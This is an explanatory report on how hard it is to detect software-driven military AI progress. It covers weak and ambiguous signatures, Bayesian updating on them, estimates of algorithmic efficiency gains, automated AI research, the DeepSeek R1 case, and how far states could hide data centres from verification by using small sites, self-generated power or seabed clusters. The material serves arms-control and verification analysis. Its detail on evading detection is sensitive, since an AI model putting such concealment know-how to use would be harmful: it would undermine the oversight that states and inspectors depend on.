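# Weak and ambiguous signs of software-driven military AI progress

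## What is a signature, and why might software progress leave few of them?

States have long judged one another's military strength by counting missiles, photographing shipyards and recording weapons tests. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that harder, because a state can now gain military power through better software as well as through more weapons. An AI model is a computer program that has learned its task from data. A more capable model might find weaknesses in a rival's networks, steer drones the state already owns or shorten the time needed to design a new missile. Much of the work of developing it takes place on computers that look the same from outside whatever they are computing. How much rival governments, inspectors and independent analysts can learn about such progress depends on the traces it leaves, which intelligence specialists call signatures.

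### Weak and ambiguous signatures

*MASINT* (2022), a primer on measurement and signature intelligence from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines a signature as "a unique set of characteristics that differentiate one item or event from another". Anything that vibrates, makes a sound, leaves a trace or gets hot or cold could have one. This definition suits a submarine, whose noise may identify it, but it is too strict for AI, because most of what an outsider can see of AI work does not identify its source. AI needs a broader definition, in which a signature is any observable trace that an activity leaves, such as heat, power use, purchases, publications or test flights. Such a trace counts as a signature even if nobody notices it or it does not reveal its cause.

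A weak signature is a trace so faint or rare that the activity can go on without anyone noticing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce an AI treaty, describes a small cluster of AI chips that fits inside a 12-metre container. Its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings, so nothing on the outside sets it apart. An ambiguous signature is visible to outsiders but fits an innocent explanation about as well as a threatening one. The study's example is a site that draws ten megawatts around the clock. The electricity company can see the load in its records, but smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals also draw power steadily.

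A signature can be both weak and ambiguous. According to *Uranium Signatures*, a technical text on detecting nuclear facilities, the heat from a uranium enrichment plant is less evident when the plant uses efficient centrifuges. The text also calls this heat "nonspecific", meaning that an analyst needs other indicators to decide whether an unknown site is nuclear. A better sensor may pick up a weak signature, but it helps much less with an ambiguous one, since a sharper photograph of a data centre (a building full of networked computers) still doesn't show what the computers are being used for.

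The two kinds of signature also lead to different mistakes. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and gives an example of each mistake. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. This is a false positive caused by an ambiguous signature. In the second, US agencies miss the introduction of a powerful new model design. This is a false negative, the typical error when signatures are weak.

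### Compute, weights and the software on top

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, such as graphics processing units, which perform many calculations at once. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, separates two uses of these chips. In training, a developer exposes a model to very large amounts of data until it learns to recognise patterns and make predictions. In inference, the developer or a customer runs the trained model on new data to get answers or actions. Training produces essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

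AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, equal to one H100 chip from the US company Nvidia. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, divides the number of simple (8-bit) operations a chip is rated to perform per second by the H100's figure, about 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. By this measure, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative capacity worldwide at more than 15 million.

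An H100-equivalent measures hardware by its specifications. It doesn't measure the quality of the methods that run on the hardware, and two laboratories with the same number of chips can end up with very different models. Algorithmic progress is improvement in those methods, so that the same compute produces a more capable model or less compute produces the same one. The AI Frontiers commentary therefore treats chips, compute and data centres as an incomplete guide to a rival's progress, and recommends that analysts also follow new algorithms, model designs and more efficient learning from data. Its example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending, by the commentary's account, considerably less than US developers spent on comparable systems. Senior US policymakers said they were surprised. The case is suggestive, but their surprise does not show that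 there was no trace to find. The public also learned what R1 could do because DeepSeek published it, and a military programme would have less reason to announce its results.

A software-driven breakout is a rapid gain in military power that comes mainly from AI algorithms, models and their use rather than from new hardware. For example, a state might load much better software onto drones it already owns, or its models might suddenly let its existing cyber units do many times more work. Doubling a drone fleet does not count, even if the drones are sophisticated, because factories, deliveries and crowded airfields would make the build-up visible. Steady improvement over many years does not count either, since rivals have time to notice it and adapt. AI-assisted weapons design is a borderline case because the advance comes from software, but someone still has to build the weapon, which leaves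 the usual traces of hardware production.

### The path from research to fielding

Nuclear analysts faced a similar problem of inference. In *Nuclear Weapon Proliferation Indicators and Observables*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Paternoster (1992) divided a weapons programme into phases and listed what an outsider might notice in each. An AI advance can be divided in the same way into seven stages, though these can overlap and some advances skip a few. A new tool for cyber operations, for example, needs no factory.

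1. Research is the search for better methods. An outsider could observe publications, a sudden fall in publications, hiring, and the movement of well-known scientists between employers.
2. Training turns a method and a body of data into a model. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list ordinary and infrared images of data centres, suppliers' records and on-site inspections as ways to find the computers involved.
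3. Internal use, or internal deployment, means that the developer runs the model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. From outside, the data centre goes on drawing power, and the best evidence of what it is doing may come from the whistleblowers and staff interviews that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider likely to be effective.
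4. In weapons design, engineers use the model to propose and simulate new weapons. Outsiders could observe the recruitment of specialists and purchases of computers or laboratory equipment, which resemble the personnel and computing indicators in Paternoster's nuclear list.
5. Testing takes the design out of the computer. ODNI describes infrared sensors that track the re-entry vehicles of ballistic missiles during flight tests, and a sensor in space can detect the flash of a nuclear explosion.
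6. Production requires factories, materials and component orders. Paternoster also counts as an indicator a building whose power supply and cooling do not fit its stated purpose.
7. Fielding puts the capability into the hands of forces that can use it in operations. Exercises, new units and deliveries to bases are observable, and ODNI notes that ground sensors can give warning of troop and vehicle movements.

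Most of the physical evidence appears in the last three stages. The first four mostly produce information, such as an idea, a file of weights or a simulated design, which can be sent by cable and gives off no noise or heat of its own. The chips that process it do get hot, but Scher and Thiergart judge that it would be difficult to tell what chips are computing from outside measures such as power consumption, at least when a well-resourced state wants to mislead. Many signatures of software progress therefore have to come from the hardware it runs on, which may look the same before and after an advance.

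The nuclear comparison also starts to break down here. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with observable infrastructure. Civilian and military AI, by contrast, are deeply integrated and often function identically. AI lacks distinguishability, the ease with which an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. An outsider has a limited set of questions to ask about a reactor's purpose, but a data centre could be serving a bank, a chatbot, a weapons laboratory or all of them on the same day.

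Chips, however, are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would do better to track them than to look for secret data centres. Tracking chips helps inspectors detect an advance that needs many new ones, but is much less helpful for detecting an advance that makes better use of chips already known to exist.

### How much a sign should change an estimate

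An analyst who notices a trace needs some rule for how far to change an estimate. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described one that participants in research sponsored by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried out:

R = P × L

P is the odds of a hypothesis before the new evidence, R is the odds afterwards, and L is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Zlotnick's example is a deployment of foreign troops to a border. If the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double. If it is equally likely either way, L is 1 and the odds do not change, even if the news is dramatic.

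The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has a record of past software-driven breakouts from which to measure them. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that a rival is attempting a breakout at 5% (odds of 1 to 19), and the only other possibility is an ordinary commercial expansion.

| Kind of sign | Present in breakouts | Present in other cases | 5% becomes, if the sign is seen | 5% becomes, if it is not seen |
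|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common but ambiguous | 90% | 60% | about 7% | about 1.3% |
| Common and distinctive | 90% | 10% | about 32% | about 0.6% |
| Weak | 10% | 5% | about 9.5% | about 4.75% |

In an illustrative set of 2,000 cases, 100 are breakouts and 1,900 are ordinary expansions. The ambiguous sign appears in 90 of the breakouts and 1,140 of the ordinary expansions, so only 90 of the 1,230 cases that show it, or about 7%, are breakouts. The distinctive sign also appears in 90 breakouts but in only 190 ordinary expansions, so about 32% of the 280 cases that show it are breakouts. Breakouts produce both signs equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often ordinary expansions produce them.

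Rapid growth in computing capacity plausibly belongs in the ambiguous row. Epoch AI, citing OpenAI's own figures, reports that the company's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. If a foreign observer saw a company in a rival country triple its capacity in a year, commercial demand could explain the growth.

Additional signs of the same sort help less when they share a cause. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the 5% to about 15%. But chip purchases, construction and power use are not independent, because a single commercial expansion produces all three. Zlotnick describes the same problem in a crisis between a large state and a small neighbour. After weeks of threats, analysts may already believe that the large state is applying pressure short of war. Troops then move to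 the border, which fits that belief almost as well as it fits an invasion, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. Paternoster similarly advised that individual nuclear indicators may mislead and that analysts must read them in the context of a whole programme.

The last column of the table covers the case where a sign is absent, and here the weak sign differs greatly from the others. It is absent in 90 of the 100 breakouts and in 1,805 of the 1,900 ordinary cases, so an analyst who looks for it and finds nothing can lower the estimate only from 5% to about 4.75%. If ten independent signs of this kind were all absent, the estimate would still be about 3%. A government's report that it found no evidence of a breakout may therefore offer little reassurance if weak signs were all it could have found.

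A common sign, even an ambiguous one, is more useful when it is missing than when it is present. If 90% of breakouts involved a large new data centre, the absence of one would cut the 5% estimate to about 1.3%. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect algorithmic progress to reduce the compute that dangerous capabilities require, which could lower that share. If it fell to 60%, the same as in ordinary cases, the presence or absence of a large new data centre would not change the estimate.

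When a weak sign appears, it may be a single report from one person, and an analyst has to decide whether to believe it. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who claimed in 1962 to have seen objects resembling medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who already thought the Soviet Union would not be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba had a reason to doubt them.

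## How much can better algorithms add while the hardware stays the same?

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a multiplier on physical compute. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by the researcher Anson Ho, gives the usual formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

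Chip orders and electricity bills reflect computing power, not improvements in algorithms. Ho illustrates those improvements with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020, yet it does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. From this difference, Ho calculates an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

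The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data. Developers now filter their data, generate some of it with other models, and use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% as much training compute. Such figures can overstate the saving, because analysts usually leave out the compute used for the larger model.

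### Estimates of the rate

No instrument records the efficiency gain, so researchers infer it by comparing models from different years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from about 230 language models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to its size and its training data:

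L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error the model makes when it predicts text, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the data. The team assumed that a year of better methods has the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage, and estimated that percentage. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months, which means that training became just under three times as efficient each year.

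This figure is best treated as a historical estimate, since it stops in 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It also relies on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. In his essay for Epoch AI, he reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

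A later study put many kinds of test on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single capability number, C, for each model. They then related it to F, the number of operations used in training:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The team's central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of about 6. The estimate of k is the weak point, because the team had enough data to calculate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family alone implies a factor of about 4 a year and another about 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to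 50.

The highest estimates concern catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. That amount fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average across levels.

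The results for single levels range from about 2× to about 30,000× per year, and some of the trend lines are fitted to only two or three models. A reader objected that two models with unusually large training budgets, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author reported in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that removing both lowered the average to 44× but left the median at 16×. He expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

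Unlike the leader, followers know that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on data that the leader's model produced. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for estimating how soon a second state could match a published model, but it is a poor guide to how fast a state with secret methods could pull ahead of everyone else. For that, Ho's best guess in early 2026 was a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His estimate includes post-training, the later phase when developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, and he called the evidence for it "pretty shoddy".

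### The same site two years later

Consider a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, roughly half its 8-bit rating. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that 40% of this capacity does useful work. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

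Suppose the chips stay the same and only the methods improve. The table shows how many such sites a developer with the original methods would need to match a developer with the improved methods.

| Rate of progress | Basis | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× a year | Low end, Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1 site | 1 site |
| 3× a year | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 sites | 9 sites |
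| 6× a year | Central estimate, Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 sites | 36 sites |
| 10× a year | Best guess, Epoch AI | 10 sites | 100 sites |

The building, the chips and the power draw are identical in every row. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6 times a year, the site ends up doing the work of 3.6 million H100-equivalents, about twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. To get the same increase from hardware, a state would have to acquire another 3.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of the roughly 15 million that existed worldwide by Epoch AI's count.

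The effect on capability is less dramatic than a multiplier of 36 sounds. On the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, better algorithms add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at a site with fixed compute. Over two years that comes to about 0.6 points, a substantial advance, though only slightly larger than the one the public has already seen between two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

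The table also compares the site with its own past, but rivals improve too, so its advantage depends on its lead over them. If everyone's methods improve sixfold a year, a six-month lead in secret methods is equivalent to having about 2.4 times the compute. At threefold a year, the same lead is equivalent to about 1.7 times. A software-driven breakout on fixed hardware would therefore require a much longer lead, or a single discovery equal to years of ordinary progress.

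### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these calculations assume the efficiency gain is the same for every user, whatever the size of their computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by removing well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Even with other published estimates added, the total gain for small models stayed below a factor of 100, whereas the 2024 study had estimated a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

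The team attributes most of the difference to two changes that become more valuable as compute grows. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, which handles many pieces in parallel. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. It reached 352-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. The other change was a better balance between model size and training data, which added a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct.

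For someone who kept using a very small computer throughout the decade, better algorithms may have increased efficiency only about 20-fold in total, or by roughly a third each year. The threefold annual rate comes from a period when the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. Part of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may have been a few old ones becoming more useful as developers used more compute.

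A 100,000-chip site can already exploit methods that favour scale, because its 100-day run uses more than 20,000 times the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used for their extrapolation. But if methods not yet discovered also help only on larger machines, the site will fall short of 9 or 36. A small secret cluster would lose more, because it could not get the full benefit of existing methods either.

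The largest model in the experiments behind these findings had only about 29 million weights, and the projection for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. The team did not run experiments on training data or on the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress. Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Better data could keep improving performance at a site with fixed hardware for years, while methods that depend on scale would eventually require more chips.

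### If AI does the research

People have made most of these improvements so far. The case for much faster progress on existing chips assumes that AI systems take over the work. Better algorithms would make the systems more capable, or let more copies run on the same chips, and the systems would then find the next improvements sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if this loop accelerates, limits on hardware would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Dangerous capabilities might then appear before governments had adapted their safeguards.

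Whether the loop accelerates depends partly on how fast ideas become harder to find. If doubling the total research effort doubles the efficiency of the algorithms, the AI workforce grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a constant rate. If it more than doubles efficiency, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, and if it less than doubles it, progress slows down. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

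The main objection is that researchers need computers as well as ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went to experiments. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

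Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious this problem is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model indicated that compute and research labour are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. A second model accounted for the growing size of the most advanced systems, on which researchers may need to test their ideas. It indicated that the two are complements, so extra researchers add little without extra chips. Which conclusion the data supports depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

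History offers some support for the pessimistic answer. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho adds that some ideas look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. There could also be ideas that work only at large scale, which a researcher with a small budget would discard. Automated researchers might get round this problem by designing more informative small experiments or by concentrating on data, but nobody has run the trial that would settle whether they can. Ho leans towards the view that limited compute would slow progress strongly, but still gives roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within one year.

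The most detailed attempt to locate the threshold is the one by Cunningham and colleagues, published in September 2026. They call the process a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. It requires that:

return to research × research gain per capability point × capability points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

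They set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues proposed. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

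To estimate how close developers are to the threshold, the team used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude models made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was roughly zero, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The team considers the survey figure very likely too high, but it also expects the gain per point to be rising and does not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

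That conclusion depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress, which the calculation takes to be threefold a year. At Ho's estimate of tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the survey figure of 9% would exceed. But if the real productivity gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the result is about 4% a point, which is below the threshold at either rate of progress. An appendix on scale adds to the uncertainty by describing an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once training compute stops growing. The survey figure is too uncertain to show whether developers are above or below the threshold.

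An acceleration might also be short or uneven. If training requires two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the fastest progress in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and slower progress in messier fields. If they are right, a sudden advance on fixed hardware would be more likely to strengthen a state's cyber units than its ability to plan a campaign.

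Two other recent papers leave the dispute over compute open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that diminishing returns probably would not prevent such an explosion, and calls the evidence on compute mixed. It judges that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are likely approaching it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) examines when AI labour can replace human researchers, but sets aside shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its results cannot show whether a fixed number of chips would be enough.

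Outsiders could look for an acceleration in benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method usually detected it within two to three months when all models sped up. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would be only about 2.6 times as likely with one as without, which would raise an initial estimate of 5% to about 12%. The method also needs scores from the models concerned, and a developer that keeps its best system private doesn't have to provide them.

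### DeepSeek: a missing sign or an unread one?

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known case of software progress that outsiders failed to anticipate. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and on several tests it came close to o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model released in late December 2024.

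According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the company trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had adapted to US export rules, mainly by slowing the links between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or a little under two months, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3 activates 37 billion of its weights for each piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces. The usual estimate of six operations per active weight per piece gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The 100,000-chip site described above could perform them in about a day.

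DeepSeek did not give a cost for R1 at first. When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the training cost at about $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. That figure covers only the step from V3 to R1.

Many commentators treated the V3 figure as the price of catching up with the United States, although the report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of building a data centre. The experiments could be the largest omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that final training runs use a similarly small share of research compute at Chinese companies and at OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was also 10%, the research behind V3 would have used nearly 28 million chip-hours. Distillation may also have lowered the reported figure, to the extent that DeepSeek's models learned from the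 outputs of larger ones.

Even so, the final run was cheap for its results, and DeepSeek had been publishing the reasons for a year. In February 2024 it described the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1. In its May report on V2, the previous model, it described a design that activates only part of the network at a time and claimed a 42.5% saving in training costs over an earlier DeepSeek model. On 20 November it released a public preview of R1 and claimed results on mathematics tests comparable to those of OpenAI's preview. It published the V3 report, which included the chip-hours used for training, about four weeks before R1.

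The reason for officials' surprise can only be inferred, because no public record shows what each of them had read. Policy towards China had concentrated on access to chips, and an official who judged Chinese developers by their hardware would have expected them to be further behind. The V3 report was also a technical document about a model that few people outside the field had used. R1 barely changed the evidence available since December, but it drew far more attention. Its free app reached the top of Apple's US download chart within a week, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January.

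DeepSeek's R1 should have been less startling, given the trend in algorithms. Epoch AI argues that if software becomes several times more efficient each year, a competent follower can be expected to get close to a leading model within months using less compute, especially with distillation. An analyst who knew the published rates of improvement and had read DeepSeek's papers could have foreseen something like R1, though perhaps not the month of its release.

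Most of the evidence of DeepSeek's progress was public but overlooked. But DeepSeek kept the cost of R1's own training private for eight months, and it still has not disclosed in full the compute used in earlier experiments. Without the company's own papers and previews, outsiders would have had little evidence except 2,048 chips running for two months, with nothing to connect them to a new model.

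## How much computing power can a state hide?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, few enough to fit in a building that attracts no attention. A state that wanted a large and lasting lead would probably need far more. To keep them secret, it would also have to hide their heat, power supply and paperwork. All of these grow with the size of the site, so the difficulty of hiding the chips depends mainly on how many there are.

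### What a data centre looks like from outside

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is usually the clearest sign of an AI data centre. According to TechSpot's account of Epoch AI's mapping work, cooling equipment at modern sites extends outside the building, around the perimeter or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it.

The power supply is visible too, because a large site needs a substation and high-voltage lines, or its own generators. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus 2 site near Memphis, it installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers saw the turbines and the site's batteries in public satellite images. Musk has said that 110,000 GB200 chips are running there, or about 275,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre also draws power unusually steadily, whereas most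 commercial buildings use much less at night.

Other signs come from people and documents. Construction requires permits and contractors, and buying equipment leaves records. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Chinese government documents about data centre projects in Xinjiang. A site also needs technicians. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Many common faults require someone to clean or reconnect a part by hand.

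The most specific sign of training is the data that chips exchange as they work, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. Someone monitoring the site's outside connections would see only small, occasional transfers.

### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs fade as a site shrinks. The table uses their figures, except that the upper power estimate for the largest site comes from Teague and colleagues.

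| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Typical cooling | What else draws as much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 megawatts (MW) | Very large water-cooled plant | The largest cryptocurrency mines and industrial plants |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, ordinary hospitals |
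| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Millions of medium-sized US businesses |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents stands out for both its power draw and its cooling plant. At 10,000, the power draw is no longer distinctive, because many other sites use 10 MW or more. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it omits many Chinese sites.

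A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling plant is still conspicuous because it looks too big for the building. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. That 3% is still a lot of buildings, so an analyst would also look at the type of cooling equipment. A data centre of this size has rows of tall towers on the ground, while an ordinary small building may have a compact unit on its roof.

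A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment. A drone or aircraft can photograph the site in much finer detail than a satellite can, but the pictures show only the outside, and a state can refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over. A site with 100 H100-equivalents doesn't need chillers either, and is just the container with ordinary air conditioning described earlier.

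These steps are steps in electrical power, and the number of H100-equivalents at each step will rise because newer chips perform more calculations per watt. A 10 MW site that opens today could hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from outside as one with older chips.

### The evidence for a 10 MW threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. They rely on an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

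The four missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test covered nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single study. In their view, the study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but not how small a site must be to escape detection, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

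In another respect, the threshold may be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country. If an agency ran such a program on 500,000 buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, the agency would have 5,000 false leads to check, several times the estimated number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

Epoch AI's experience suggests that searching is the harder task. It usually starts with news reports, rumours and existing databases, then confirms details with permits, company documents and satellite images. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says it won't find some obscure sites this way, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. 100 MW is ten times the threshold from Clymer's test, and most data centre owners in the United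 States are not trying to hide anything.

### When the owner is trying to hide

Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable. For example, a site that generates its own electricity does not appear in the electricity company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site near the top of that range would be hard to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated. The public does not know what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

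Teague and colleagues examined one extreme case in detail, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. An undersea cable could supply the 150 to 200 MW it needs, and the sea would cool it. Once running, it would be hard to detect. Its heat would usually disperse before warming the surface enough for a satellite to detect. An underwater microphone could pick up the hum of its transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, so in most cases the microphone would have to be inside the state's own territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the sound alone would do little to identify the cluster.

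Building it would be much harder to conceal. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require a similar pressure-resistant hull. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle heavy power cables. Most of these ships carry transponders that outsiders can track. After construction, repairs would keep bringing ships back to the same spot.

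The study concludes that a state would more probably choose an underground site or a building that looks like an ordinary factory than a site on the seabed. Either might be easier to detect once it was running, but would be far simpler to build and maintain. Surveillance of a seabed site works best during construction. This is a problem for any future inspection agreement, because the clearest signs of a site may already be gone if it was finished before monitoring began.

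### Counting chips

Analysts can also try to account for every chip and see how many are missing. This is feasible because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

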